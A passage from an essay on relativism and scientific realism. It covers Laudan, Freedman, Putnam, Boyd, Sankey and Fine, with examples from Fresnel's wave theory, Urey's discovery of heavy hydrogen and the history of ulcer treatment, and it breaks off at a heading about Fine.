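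That leaves communities with different goals. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan attributed to Kuhn a hierarchical picture of scientific disagreement. In this picture, scientists settle disagreements about facts by appeal to methods, and disagreements about methods by appeal to aims. Nothing ranks above aims, so scientists who disagree about them can only follow their tastes. Laudan replaced this hierarchy with what he called the reticulated model, in which theories, methods and aims rank equally. Scientists can hold one or two of them fixed and use them to criticise the third.

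Drug trials show how a finding can change a method. Once doctors learned that patients often feel better because they expect to, it made sense to give some of them a dummy pill without telling them. When it emerged that the doctors' own expectations also influenced the results, it made sense not to tell the doctors who was getting the dummy pill either. Laudan's example of a change in aims comes from the eighteenth century. Natural philosophers had wanted to confine science to what observation could establish, but their best new theories, of electricity and heat for instance, relied on invisible fluids and particles. Over time they gave up that aim, and most came to accept that one may test a hypothesis about invisible things by its observable consequences.

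Laudan also gave a general rule for criticising aims, that one should drop an aim if there is no reason to believe anyone can achieve it. His example was the aim of being in two places at once. He wrote that continuing to hold a goal one believes to be unrealizable in principle "makes nonsense of the notion of rational action". Scientists can apply the rule with the knowledge they already have, since our theories imply a good deal about what can be done.

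A realist has to be careful with this rule, because Laudan applied it to truth. He argued that finding true theories is an unrealizable goal, because we could not tell if we had reached it. The realist's best reply is probably that a goal can be worth pursuing if there are fallible signs of progress towards it, even if we can never be certain of having reached it. But realists and Laudan disagree about whether there are such signs, so a realist would have to win that argument before taking over the whole of Laudan's defence.

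### The objections of Siegel and Worrall

In 1990 Siegel objected that Laudan's rule about aims is not naturalistic. Science can show that an aim is out of reach, but no experiment establishes that we should therefore abandon it.

Freedman, who had defended Laudan in an earlier paper, answers that Siegel confuses two meanings of "natural". The word can contrast with the supernatural or the a priori (what we could know without experience), or with the normative (what people ought to do). Naturalists in the philosophy of science reject only a priori knowledge. Which norms scientists follow is an empirical question, and Laudan had pointed out that scientists regularly object in controversies that an aim is unrealizable. So a naturalist can find the rule by looking at what scientists do.

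This answers half of Siegel's objection. Studying what scientists do will show that many of them follow the rule, but Siegel wanted to know why anyone should. Freedman borrows a partial answer from Kuhn, who argued that scientists who want to improve scientific knowledge should keep their habits if those habits serve certain essential functions and no others would serve those functions as well. As in Laudan's conditional rules, the "should" depends on having that aim, and it gives no reason to someone who doesn't have it.

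Laudan did not think this was much of a loss. In "Aim-less Epistemology", a reply to Siegel, he resisted the idea of a rationality independent of anybody's aims. He held that even the question of what makes evidence good presupposes that we want something from it, such as theories that predict well. Philosophers usually treat deriving what people ought to do from what they do as a fallacy, but Laudan asked "where's the fun in being a naturalist" if one may not commit it. Freedman thinks Laudan never answered Siegel adequately.

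John Worrall, a British philosopher of science, raised a different difficulty when he reviewed *Science and Values* in 1988. If every corner of the triangle can change, including the standards by which we judge changes, then any claim that science has progressed holds only by the standards we happen to have now. Worrall thought this was relativism, though Laudan did not call it that, and that only a core of method that never changes could prevent it.

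The drug trials illustrate what he had in mind. Doctors changed their procedures because they learned of new ways in which a useless pill might seem to work. They may have been following the same general rule all along, that one should test a hypothesis against its plausible rivals. If so, their method stayed the same while their list of rivals grew.

Laudan replied the following year in "If It Ain't Broke, Don't Fix It". He argued that we can and should judge past science by whether it brought us closer to what we now value, and that this does not require permanent standards. Standards can change for good reasons, as they did in the drug trials, and we could not improve them if we were unable to revise them.

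Neither Worrall nor Laudan quite wins this argument. Worrall's general rule does seem to have survived a great deal of change, but it gives little guidance, because communities that disagree deeply also disagree about which rivals are plausible. Laudan is right that a standard can be useful without being permanent. But someone who judges progress by present aims will find it hard to explain why the judgement should matter to people with other aims, who are the people the relativist has in mind.

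### Freedman's harmless relativism

Freedman develops Worrall's worry from within naturalism. She argues that Laudan can avoid relativism only if the rule about unrealizable aims holds for all scientific traditions, and she considers three ways he might understand the rule.

Laudan could regard the rule as a feature of present-day science. That fits naturalism best, but then the rule may change like everything else in the triangle. Freedman suggests that it is itself a higher-order aim, which tells scientists when to give up other aims, and Laudan held that aims change. He could also say that all scientific traditions happen to follow the rule. That would be a historical claim, and Laudan himself denied that scientists have abandoned aims only because they thought them unrealizable. Or he could say that the rule is part of what "rational" means. The rule would then be a truth about words,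 which is not a naturalistic justification, and Freedman thinks it is false anyway. She argues that people can pursue aims they are bound to fail at without being irrational, and her examples include working for world peace, resolving never to fight with one's mother, and the physicist Ronald Mallett's research on time travel.

Freedman concludes that no rule of this kind is independent of all traditions. Within a tradition there are good and bad reasons for changing theories, methods or aims. When two traditions have conflicting ideas of a good reason, reasons can't settle the dispute, and something else does. She thinks this conclusion applies to naturalists generally and that they should accept it.

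This argument shows that naturalists must treat their standards as contingent, since scientists might not have adopted them and may yet give them up, but it does not follow that the merits of those standards are relative. We can learn only by experience that lead melts at about 327°C, yet it melts at that temperature for everyone. One method may likewise give the right answer more often than another as a contingent matter of fact, and this would still be true for everyone. Realists who defend scientific method by its reliability depend on this possibility.

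Freedman's argument requires not only contingency but also actual traditions whose standards conflict so deeply that nothing they share can settle their disagreement. For these she cites Kuhn and feminist philosophers of science such as Helen Longino, and she says that a proliferation of good and bad reasons is "more likely" than not. She may be right, but that is a historical question, and her paper doesn't examine the history.

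Freedman calls the resulting relativism benign. Her relativist can still distinguish what a person thinks is rational from what is rational by the standards of that person's community, so individuals can make mistakes. The relativist can also call standards objective in the sense that members of the community agree on them and can check one another. The relativist loses only an overall ranking of traditions with conflicting standards, which Freedman thinks a naturalist will hardly miss.

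### When a whole community is wrong

Whether this relativism is harmless depends on whether she can also say that a community is mistaken. Sometimes she can, because most members of a community may break their own rules. If doctors agree that they should compare a treatment with a rival before recommending it, but nearly all of them recommend bland food for ulcers without doing so, then those doctors are at fault by their own standards.

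She can also say that the doctors of 1970 were wrong about bacteria, however well supported their opinion was by the standards of the time, because relativism about justification does not make truth relative. She would base this on the evidence we have now. The doctors of 1970 would probably have accepted it as evidence, since they too wanted to know which patients had another ulcer after treatment. If so, they and today's doctors belong to one tradition, and the relativism does not apply to their disagreement.

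This matters when the standards themselves are bad. Freedman lists "strive only for fundable goals" among the rules that a tradition might adopt about its aims. Suppose a field adopts this rule, and its members gradually come to think a result important, and then well supported, if it attracts money. They all follow the rules, and they all agree. An outsider can object that they are doing badly by his standards. Freedman's relativist will accept this, but she has to add that they are doing well by their own standards and that neither set of standards is better than the other. She therefore can't call this kind of professional adaptation a fault, although it is what anyone who relies on scientific consensus most needs to detect.

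Laudan's conditional rules would help Freedman. If the members of the field still want to know what cures ulcers, it is a matter of fact whether looking at the money helps them find out, and they can be wrong about it however firmly they agree. Freedman accepts conditional rules but doesn't use them to criticize a community's own judgement. Doing so would take her some way back from relativism, because a method that fails to find cures fails whoever uses it. If the members no longer care what cures ulcers, no conditional rule about finding cures applies to them, but then their agreement is hardly evidence about ulcers.

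Kitcher argues that if every piece of advice about inquiry would be reversed in some other context, then making such advice relative to context amounts to giving it up. This bears on how much advice a relativist of this sort can give. Freedman denies that her position leaves her with nothing to say about rationality, and within a settled tradition she is right. But people ask for advice most urgently when they suspect that the tradition has gone wrong.

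In *The Threat of Cultural Relativism*, Dell'Utri (2008) draws on Putnam to recommend fallibilism, the view that any statement may need revision, including those a whole culture takes for granted. Unlike a sceptic, a fallibilist does not demand perfect evidence and doubts a statement only when there is a reason to. This view may appeal to philosophers who want to be able to criticise a whole community, because it allows that an entire community can be wrong, but it does not provide a way to identify which communities are wrong.

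Dell'Utri's account of objectivity is less satisfactory. He thinks a conclusion is objective if the participants in a discussion find it good enough after they have gone through all the arguments and it is clear that nobody could produce new evidence. This has the same problem as Habermas's ideal discussion, since the stomach specialists of 1970 may well have thought they had reached that point.

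### From grounds to meaning

Even if steps 1 to 4 are correct and every justification is relative to a community, the argument still needs steps 5 and 6 to reach relativism about truth.

A realist can accept step 5, which is a claim about his grounds for calling a theory true. He can find out whether a theory is true only by looking at the evidence, and when the evidence is good he calls the theory true. Step 6 is a claim about what he means when he does so. A nurse's only ground for saying that a child has a fever may be that the thermometer shows 39 degrees, but that is not what she means, because she knows that thermometers can be faulty. In the same way, a realist can call a theory true because it has passed the tests his community accepts, and mean something that would be false if those tests were misleading.

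The step from 5 to 6 requires the extra premise that being true consists in being accepted. This is the actual-consensus definition of truth, and combined with the T-scheme it implies an absurd claim about electrons and ulcers. Naturalism does not imply this premise, and Quine, for example, was a naturalist who did not rely on it.

Another, smaller problem with the step is that being justified by a community's standards is different from being accepted by the community. A community may accept a theory that fails its own tests or reject one that passes them, so even defining truth as justification would not establish step 6 as it stands.

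*Relativism, Truth and Implicit Commitments* (Westacott 2000) gives the relativist's reasons for accepting the extra premise. In everyday life and in science, we can harmlessly distinguish how we decide what is true from what is true. But a philosopher who applies this distinction to all our beliefs at once seems to imagine someone comparing our whole picture of the world with the world itself, which nobody can do. The relativist concludes that the general idea of truth beyond our ways of deciding is empty. Westacott quotes the American pragmatist William James as saying that the reason why we call things true "is the reason why they are true".

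This argument relies on step 1 again, but step 1 is too weak to support it. We can't compare all our beliefs with the world at once, but we can learn that any one of them was false, as doctors did with stomach acid, and we can reasonably suppose that some beliefs we still hold are false too. A naturalist can draw this conclusion from the history of science, without relying on anything outside science.

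Some relativists would reject step 6, because they do not think that "true" means "accepted". On John MacFarlane's theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, whether it is true that Galileo knew that the earth moves depends on the standards in play when someone assesses the claim. The claim itself is about Galileo and does not mention anyone's standards. A relativist of this kind needs a separate argument based on how we use words like "know", which steps 1 to 5 do not provide.

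### Putnam on being right and seeming right

Putnam, then still an internal realist, attacked the conclusion directly in *Why reason can't be naturalized* (1982), which began as a lecture at Berkeley in April 1981. He treats cultural relativism, the view that a culture's norms determine what is reasonable, as a form of naturalism inspired by anthropology and history instead of physics.

He compares the cultural relativist to a philosopher who believes that everything he can talk about is constructed out of his own experiences, and who then adds that the same is true of you and your experiences. The addition makes no sense on the philosopher's own theory, because that theory says you and your experiences are constructed out of his.

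An American relativist might think that "true" means "correct by the norms of my culture". When Karl, a German, says that snow is white, the relativist says Karl means that snow is white by German norms. But this is the relativist's own statement, so by his theory it means that, by American norms, it is correct that snow is white by German norms. Whatever he says about other cultures turns into a statement about his own. If he adds that Germans are in the same position with regard to Americans, he can only mean that this, too, is correct by American norms.

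He could instead say that truth is simply what the norms of his own culture certify. Putnam calls this cultural imperialism and points out that it is no longer relativism, since it gives everyone the same truth. Putnam thinks it refutes itself, at least in a modern liberal culture. Our norms don't settle philosophical questions, so they don't certify the statement that truth is what our norms certify. If that statement is true, it is therefore not true. Putnam extends the argument to every theory that identifies truth with what people agree on, or would agree on in the long run, because people don't agree on those theories.

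Step 6 is a theory of this kind, and scientists have no consensus in favour of it. A naturalist can't reply that step 6 concerns only scientific claims and isn't one itself, because he regards philosophy as part of science. A critic of naturalism can, but he doesn't need to, since he doesn't believe step 6. He claims only that naturalistic realists are committed to it, and if it refutes itself, that counts against their position. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't rescue the realist, who still has to show that he isn't committed to step 6. He can show this by appealing to the difference between grounds and meaning.

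Putnam does explain what anyone who accepted step 6 would lose. In *Reason, Truth and History* he had complained that a relativist cannot distinguish between being right and thinking he is right. The lecture ends with a similar claim, that if no thought is right or wrong "beyond being the verdict of the moment", then our thoughts are not about anything and we are not really thinkers. For a relativist whose standard is the community, an individual can still be wrong by disagreeing with the others, but the community can't be wrong about anything it now accepts.

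Step 2 also faces a related objection. Westacott explains Putnam's view by comparing research to football. Players can't abolish the offside rule during a match, since only an authority outside the game can change it. Researchers have no such authority above them and can challenge any of their standards as they work. For example, the principle that every event has a cause was basic to science until quantum physics led scientists to question it. What a community accepts today therefore doesn't finally settle what counts as a good reason, even for its own members. Westacott considers this decisive against defining rationality by describing a community's norms, but he defends a more careful relativism that doesn't do so.

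The objection is good but limited, because it rests on a fact about cultures that tolerate criticism. Putnam accepts that the definition would not refute itself in a totalitarian culture that made it official dogma. He replies that it would still be wrong there, because every culture's norms are partly vague, unreasonable or inconsistent, as our norms about women have been, and people need reason to interpret and correct them. But even where people can criticise norms freely, they start from standards they already have, so two communities that improve their standards in this way need not end up with the same ones.

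Putnam believed that his argument works as well against relativism about justification as against relativism about truth, but this seems to be a mistake. If the American relativist says only that Karl's belief is well supported by German standards, he has made a statement about German standards, and that statement can be true for everybody. He doesn't have to translate it into a statement about American norms, because he has not made truth relative to anything. He may have to admit that his own case for relativism is good only by his own standards. That is awkward if he hopes to persuade people with other standards, but it is not a contradiction.

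A realist who has rejected step 6 must therefore still answer step 4, and he cannot do so by defining truth more carefully. He has to show either that a community's accepted standards do not settle what counts as justification, or that something does rank the standards of different communities.

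## Realist replies: success, reliable methods and approximate truth

Realists have tried to show both. Against step 2, they reply that a method justifies a belief if it tends to lead people to the truth, whether or not their community accepts the method. If a hospital adopts a thermometer whose readings don't follow patients' temperatures, its nurses will be wrong about who has a fever even if they follow the hospital's rules perfectly. Against step 3, realists reply that communities with different standards can still compare how well their methods predict what happens.

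These replies are aimed at relativism about justification. Most realists also want a reason to think that scientific theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe. That requires the no-miracles argument, which is much more controversial.

### Rules of method as instruments

Sankey holds that how to investigate the world is an empirical question, because people did not make the world and can't know in advance which methods will work. Like Laudan, he regards rules of method as instruments, which are good if they in fact help people reach their aims.

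Sankey differs from Laudan about aims. Conditional rules don't explain why any particular aim is worth having, and Sankey answers that truth is the ultimate aim of science and gives the lesser aims their value. On this view, accurate prediction matters to science because it is a sign of truth. This won't persuade someone who does not care about truth, but such a person has no reason to deny that one method is better than another at finding it.

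Sankey accepts the historical part of step 3. He thinks rules of method vary between periods and between fields, and that scientists who follow different rules can rationally disagree. But differences between rules don't make them equally good.

A relativist will object that anyone who judges a method reliable has to use some method to do so, and will use the one his community taught him. This is true, but it concerns how people find out whether a method is reliable. The thermometer was accurate or inaccurate before anyone checked it. So the standards a community accepts settle only what its members regard as justified, and step 2 is false as it stands. This reply is not very useful by itself, because a community that can't discover whether its methods are reliable can't improve them. The realist also needs a test that people with different standards can apply.

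### A standard that rivals can share

Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, argues against constructivists, who think that scientists' theories partly make the world that scientists study. He points out that aeroplanes don't often crash, although engineers rely on very sophisticated theory to design them. Constructivists can't explain this by saying that the engineers' paradigm defines an aeroplane as something that stays up. Boyd also notes that Kuhn himself recognised anomalies, observations that scientists can't explain within their paradigm. If the paradigm fixed everything they observed, there would be no anomalies.

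Predictions of new phenomena are an especially good test, because a theory's author may have designed it to fit the known facts but cannot have designed it to fit unknown ones. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, who believed that light consists of particles, worked out that if Fresnel were right there would be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. He thought this absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. People who disagreed about what light is could still agree about whether the spot was there.

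Boyd also warns that tests of this kind are neutral only between particular rivals, usually within one scientific tradition, so they don't show that anyone can step outside all traditions. A community might not care about predictions, but few can be wholly indifferent to whether their expectations come true. *Why Is It Rational to Believe Scientific Theories Are True?* (Sankey 2006) describes an argument of this sort by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Rescher argues that people have to act on their beliefs to survive, and nature does not adjust itself to what they believe. A false belief sometimes leads to success, but he finds it incredible that a method which systematically produced errors would keep leading to success.

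This shows that step 3 is too strong. Communities that want to predict events can rank their methods, at least roughly, by how often the predictions are correct. However, this ranking concerns only observable events. Poisson could have accepted the spot, used Fresnel's mathematics to predict other spots, and remained undecided about whether light is a wave.

### The no-miracles argument

Before he became an internal realist, Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for going further. In 1975 he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Calculations about electrons keep giving the right answers, which is very strange if there are no electrons but unsurprising if electrons exist and behave roughly as physicists think.

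Boyd applied this reasoning to scientific methods as well as to theories. He began by agreeing with Kuhn that these methods depend heavily on the theories scientists already accept. Theories influence what scientists measure, how they measure it and which sources of error they try to rule out. Any finite set of data fits infinitely many generalisations, and scientists take seriously only a few, mainly those that their existing theories make plausible.

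Constructivists conclude that such methods could discover the truth only about a world that the theories had helped to make. Boyd proposes instead that the theories are approximately true. If so, methods based on them will be fairly reliable and lead to better theories, which will in turn improve the methods.

The discovery of heavy hydrogen depended on theory. Hot hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few wavelengths, known as the Balmer series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, one way to check a new spectrometer, an instrument for measuring wavelengths, is to see whether it reproduces this series. In 1931 the American chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues used the same lines to look for a kind of hydrogen with a nucleus about twice as heavy as usual. Atomic theory implied that the heavier nucleus would shift the red line by about 0.18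 nanometres, less than one part in three thousand. The theory of evaporation implied that ordinary hydrogen would boil off faster, so they evaporated several litres of liquid hydrogen to concentrate the heavy kind. They found faint lines at the calculated wavelengths, and these were stronger in the concentrated gas than in ordinary hydrogen.

Someone without these theories would have had no reason to look there, to evaporate the hydrogen first, or to treat the comparison with ordinary hydrogen as a check against flaws in the instrument. On Boyd's explanation, the experiment worked because the theories were roughly right about nuclei and evaporation, and it is hard to think of a better one.

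Not every reliable method depends on a true theory in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people kept trusting microscope images after Ernst Abbe changed the theory of the microscope by showing the importance of diffraction, the spreading of light around small objects. One reason Hacking gave was that they could manipulate what they were looking at and see the effects. Boyd's argument is therefore strongest where scientists use theory to decide what to do, as Urey did.

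It also leaves the first good theories unexplained. If reliable methods require approximately true theories, no reliable method can have produced the earliest of them. Boyd, in *Realism, Approximate Truth, and Philosophical Method*, accepts this and says that their appearance was in an important sense accidental. His account therefore still relies on some luck, but one lucky start is much easier to believe in than centuries of repeated luck, and naturalists never claimed that science was bound to succeed.

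### From successful theories to good rules

Sankey's version starts from the rules scientists use to eliminate theories. The theories that are left are often very successful, and he argues that the best explanation is that the rules "screen for truth". To test this, he imagines a theory that satisfies every rule. It predicts surprising new facts, unifies subjects that had seemed unrelated and is extremely simple, yet everything it implies about unobservable things is false. He thinks such a theory could succeed only by luck, and that lucky guesses do not regularly succeed in our world.

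Sankey admits that a full defence would have to eliminate every rival explanation, and he deals with only one. In his 2006 paper he finds a similar gap in the reasoning of another realist, Alan Musgrave, who held that it is reasonable to accept the best explanation of a fact as true if it is also satisfactory. Sankey objects that someone could agree that an explanation is best and still accept only what it implies about observable things.

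He thinks realists can close the gap only by making assumptions about the world. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, for example, argues that there are natural kinds, groups of things whose properties hold together. This is why people who have examined a few samples of copper can reliably predict how the next one will behave. The assumption is plausible, but van Fraassen could use it, like any other theory, without believing in the hidden structure that is supposed to hold the properties together. So realists have to defend the practice of believing good explanations, and this leads to the charge of circularity.

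### Is the argument circular?

Arthur Fine, an American philosopher, objected that realists rely on the kind of inference that is in dispute. They infer that theories are true because truth best explains their success, but antirealists deny that an explanation involving unobservable things deserves belief just because it is the best one.

The Greek philosopher Stathis Psillos answered in a 1999 book by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to reach the conclusion that this rule is reliable. The premises of the no-miracles argument are that scientific methods depend on theories and that these methods work. Its conclusion is that the theories are approximately true, and hence that inference to the best explanation, which scientists used to arrive at them, is reliable.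 The argument uses that rule, but the rule's reliability is not one of its premises. Psillos thinks such an argument can justify its conclusion provided the rule is in fact reliable. Some rule-circular arguments are unavoidable, since anyone who defends logic has to reason logically.

The distinction is sound, but rule-circular arguments are easy to construct. Igor Douven imagines scientists who always infer the worst explanation. Their theories fail badly. The worst explanation of this failure is that their rule is reliable, so they conclude that it is. Their argument is no more circular than the realist's, but they can see for themselves that their predictions keep failing. A rule that supports itself therefore deserves trust only if the people who use it also succeed at something they can check independently. Psillos also relies on the idea that a reliable rule can justify beliefs before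 anyone has proved it reliable. A relativist who rejected that idea in the reply to step 2 will reject it here too.

Boyd conceded a kind of circularity but suggested comparing the realist's and the empiricist's whole accounts of scientific knowledge, instead of judging the disputed inference by itself. Arguing for palm reading by reading palms would be absurd, because we already have reason to distrust it, but everyone uses inference to the best explanation. *Believing Existence Abductions* mentions van Fraassen's own example of hearing scratching in the wall, noticing that his cheese has disappeared, and concluding that he has a mouse.

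Van Fraassen can infer that the mouse exists, since mice are observable, and refuse to draw the same kind of inference about electrons. Boyd thinks this compromise is unstable. Even in predicting observable events, scientists rely on theoretical judgments about which generalisations are worth considering. If those judgments are worthless, so are the predictions. An empiricist might reply that scientists' methods have worked so far, whatever the reason, and will probably continue to work. Boyd points out that this too is a generalisation from a finite record, and infinitely many descriptions of "scientists' methods" fit the record. For example, scientists usually redesign their measurements when they have a better theory. The natural reason to expect this habit to keep working is that the better theory is probably closer to the truth about what they are measuring, but the empiricist can't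 give that reason.

This is Boyd's most persuasive argument because it shifts the burden of proof to his opponents. It has less force against van Fraassen, who thinks people can be rational without justifying their expectations.

### Whether survival explains success

Van Fraassen also offered a rival explanation of why theories succeed. He wrote that every scientific theory "is born into a life of fierce competition" and that only the successful ones survive. On his account, the success of current theories is no more surprising than the ability of living species to find food.

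Competition among theories explains why scientists now hold successful ones, but it doesn't explain why any particular theory is successful. If a choir admits only people who can sing in tune, its admission policy explains why all the members can, but not why Maria can, which has more to do with her ear and her training. Similarly, competition may explain why the physicists of 1931 were using an atomic theory that had passed its earlier tests. It doesn't explain why the theory then passed a new test when Urey looked for the shifted lines.

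Van Fraassen can add that surviving theories fit actual regularities in nature and will go on fitting them. That helps to explain new successes, but the explanation now rests on the claim that the theory is right about observable events in general, including those nobody has yet observed, rather than on competition. A realist will ask why the theory is right about these events if it is wrong about what causes them. Van Fraassen replies that not every regularity has an explanation, and that science doesn't have to provide one. Someone can hold this view consistently, but only by giving up a question that scientists would normally try to answer.

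### Successful theories that turned out to be false

Laudan used discarded theories, such as that of the ether, to attack the connection between success and truth. He suggested that for every successful theory we still believe, there were half a dozen that had worked well although the things they described do not exist. Such cases are the basis for what philosophers call the pessimistic induction, the argument that if most successful theories of the past were false, ours probably are too. According to Sankey's *Scientific Realism: An Elaboration and a Defence*, Laudan also cited theories that had little success in their own time but that we now regard as roughly right, including eighteenth-century chemical atomism and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift.

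Selective realists answer by restricting the claim that success is a sign of truth. Musgrave and Psillos count only success in predicting new phenomena, which removes several of Laudan's examples. Kitcher and Psillos also credit only the parts of a theory responsible for its success. Fresnel believed in the ether, and his theory predicted a new phenomenon, the bright spot. But his derivation needed only the idea that light spreads out and combines as waves do, and physicists kept this idea when they gave up the ether. Niels Bohr's 1913 theory, the first to explain the hydrogen lines, had electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits. Physicists later abandoned the orbits but kept the energy levels and the effect of the nucleus's mass, which is what Urey needed.

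One worry is that these judgments depend on hindsight. Fresnel's contemporaries could hardly imagine waves without something for the waves to travel in. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, objects in *Realism* that there seems to be no way to identify the indispensable parts of a theory when it is proposed, and that this can be hard even afterwards. His example is Sadi Carnot's 1824 memoir on heat engines. Carnot showed that the efficiency of any engine working between two temperatures has a limit, and physicists still accept this. But in his proof he falsely assumed that heat is a substance which engines pass on without using any up, and the proof seems to depend on that assumption.

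Selective realism also risks being trivial, since any consistent theory is right about something. Boyd compares the realist to an evolutionary biologist. Biologists have no general formula for how much natural selection and how much chance contributed to a trait, but their explanations are not arbitrary, because each has to agree with what geologists, geneticists and others have found independently. He thinks realists can similarly check their claims about which parts of a theory were right.

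He also observes that scientists often accept a new theory partly because it preserves certain features of the old one, and that the new theory then implies that those features were approximately true. This continuity might show realists which parts of the old theory were right. But Boyd admits in his 1983 paper that it is not good evidence for realism by itself, because a constructivist can attribute it to scientists' conventions, which require new theories to keep those features. He thinks it is the reliability of scientific methods that favours the realist explanation.

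He therefore accepts a historical case as refuting his account only if the scientists' methods were as routinely reliable as those of the most mature twentieth-century sciences, and their theories were so wrong that nothing true in them could explain that reliability. He thinks there are no such cases. He may be mistaken, but this is the sort of claim a naturalist ought to make, because historians can test it.

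Kyle Stanford made a different historical argument in a 2006 book. Scientists who infer the best explanation can choose only among the explanations they have thought of. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time supported just as well. Darwin, for example, proposed that the parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles that form the same parts in its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. If scientists usually miss such alternatives, today's scientists probably do too.

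The doctors of 1970, who overlooked bacteria, are another example. A selective realist can say that the explanation they missed did not overturn everything they believed, since reducing stomach acid did help ulcers heal. But that surviving belief is close to what doctors could observe, and their explanation failed. If realists respond to such cases by believing less and less about hidden causes, they end up close to van Fraassen's position.

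Selective realism is strongest where scientists can use something they cannot observe directly, such as atomic nuclei, in many independent ways, and weak where a theory only accounts for what people have already observed. This position is reasonable, but it requires realists to argue for each theory separately, and the success of science as a whole gives them much less support.

### Starting from particular cases

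The relativist can still raise the sceptical puzzle that any rule for justifying beliefs needs another rule to justify it. Sankey answers with an idea from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, that we can know many particular things without first having a rule. We know, for instance, that it is raining or that a man who was ill has recovered, and we can judge rules by whether they give the right answers in such cases.

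His example is the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of central Africa whom the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s. To settle a question, they gave poison to a chicken and took its death or survival as the answer. Azande and Europeans had different standards of evidence, but both could tell whether a sick man had recovered or a journey had ended safely, and so could check the oracle's answers against what happened.

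The Azande poison oracle is not so easy to test in practice. The Azande knew that it sometimes failed, and they explained the failures by bad poison, broken taboos or witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard wrote that he had used it to run his own household and found it as satisfactory a way as any. But many household decisions would turn out well enough whether the chicken lived or died, so they don't test the oracle. Someone would have to record its answers to questions whose outcome became clear later, and count every failure, including those the Azande could explain.

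A relativist may object that the Azande would also claim to know particular cases of witchcraft, so each community starts from its own cases. The best reply is to start from the cases that communities share. Sankey thinks there are plenty, because people with different theories live among the same everyday objects, and he regards ordinary beliefs about these objects as justified until there is a reason to doubt them. He grants that science sometimes conflicts with common sense, but he thinks it usually corrects only the explanation of what people see. For example, the sun still appears to cross the sky, and astronomers explain why. This reply won't satisfy a sceptic who doubts everything, but a relativist who thinks that communities have justified beliefs can't reject every particular case.

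The shared cases can show that the oracle is a poor guide to who will recover, but by themselves they do not show that there are no witches or that there are electrons. To support those claims, a realist has to go back to inference to the best explanation.

### If the realist reply fails

If the no-miracles argument fails completely, and nobody has good reason to believe what theories imply about unobservable things, the result is the position of van Fraassen and Laudan, which Sankey calls scientific scepticism. Neither denies that the facts make a theory true or false, and the facts are the same for everybody. Both can also judge one theory better than another because it is right about more observable things or has survived harder tests. A person can doubt that electrons exist without thinking that they exist for physicists but not for other people.

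Sankey thinks this scepticism is hard to maintain. Physicists often predict an observable event by reasoning about its unobservable cause, and he argues that if the event supports the theory at all, it must support the claim about the cause. The sceptic can answer that another theory with different causes might make the same prediction. Boyd replies that two such theories need not be equally well supported, because one may fit much better with what scientists have already established. The argument then depends again on whether those established theories are approximately true.

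A realist who loses that argument can still reject steps 2 and 3, because he needs only to claim that some methods predict observable events more reliably than others, whoever uses them. If he wins it, he can also say that a successful community has probably learned something about the hidden causes of those events. Either way, unlike Freedman's relativist, he can criticise a field whose members come to think a result is well supported when it attracts money.

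But these arguments concern methods, and a consensus shows only that scientists agree. To trust a particular consensus, a realist also has to know that its members reached it by the reliable methods, and not in one of the other ways their profession can produce agreement.

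## Views that tie truth to the current state of inquiry

Some philosophers think that realists invite the charge of relativism by claiming too much about truth. These philosophers accept the results of science but drop part of what realists say about truth, which leaves critics less to attack. But if truth stays close to what scientists now accept, nobody may be able to say that a whole scientific community is wrong. We can say this fairly easily of the stomach specialists of 1970, because we know what they missed, but it is harder to say of a field whose members all agree today.

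### Fine's natural ontological attitude

Fine, who objected that realists argue in a circle, proposed an alternative in 1984 that he called the natural ontological attitude, or NOA. He recommends accepting well-tested scientific results the way most people believe there is milk in the fridge, without a theory of what makes the belief true. If chemists have established that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms, we should believe that such molecules exist and contain two hydrogen atoms, as firmly as the evidence justifies. Fine thought that realists and antirealists both accept this much, and he called it the core position.

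Realists hold that accepted theories stand in a special relation to a world outside all theories. Sankey and Ginev (2011), in *The Scope and Multidimensionality of the Scientific Realism Debate*, explain that Fine disputes this relation, though he allows that belief in it may motivate scientists. Fine thought realism gave meaning to Einstein's work and replaced the religious paradise of Einstein's youth, but this is not evidence that realism is correct.

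Antirealists add a theory of truth or a rule about what we may believe. In *And not anti-realism either* (1984), Fine criticised the acceptance theory of truth, which he found in Putnam, Rorty and Kuhn. It holds that a claim is true if the right people would accept it in the right circumstances. One of his objections is that the theory never finishes explaining why a claim is true. Suppose "Bacteria cause ulcers" is true because competent doctors would accept it. Then the claim that competent doctors would accept it must also be true. By the same theory, that second claim is true only because competent people would accept it, and so on. If we can understand the claim about doctors without such a theory, we can understand the claim about bacteria without one.

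This criticism does not show that we should adopt Fine's own attitude. Rouse warns in *Arguing for the Natural Ontological Attitude* that unless Fine's positive reasons for it are adequate, philosophers will probably respond to his attack by looking for better arguments about realism.

Fine's attitude handles the case of the doctors of 1970 well. Someone who held it then would have shared their belief that bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers, and would later have found out that he was wrong, just as he might find out that he was wrong about the milk. Since Fine does not define truth as acceptance, he has no reason to say that the earlier belief was true for its time.

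A field that is going wrong today is a harder case for Fine, because he recommends trusting the results that science has certified, and in practice each field certifies its own. Axtell (2016), in *The Cartesian Anxiety and the View from Nowhere*, describes Fine's argument that philosophers often commit a fallacy when they infer that research findings are objective because the method was fair or impersonal. So Fine can accept that a field might follow impartial procedures and still be mistaken.

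Fine rejects any general account of what makes science rational, and advises us to judge each piece of science by the standards of evidence that scientists use. If the members of a field have come to count a result as well supported when it attracts money, someone following this advice has to choose between their standards and those of other scientists. The sensible choice is to ask whether other scientists would find the evidence convincing. Fine can make that choice, but he can't give a general reason for it without some of the philosophy he wanted to avoid.

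### Is Fine a realist after all?

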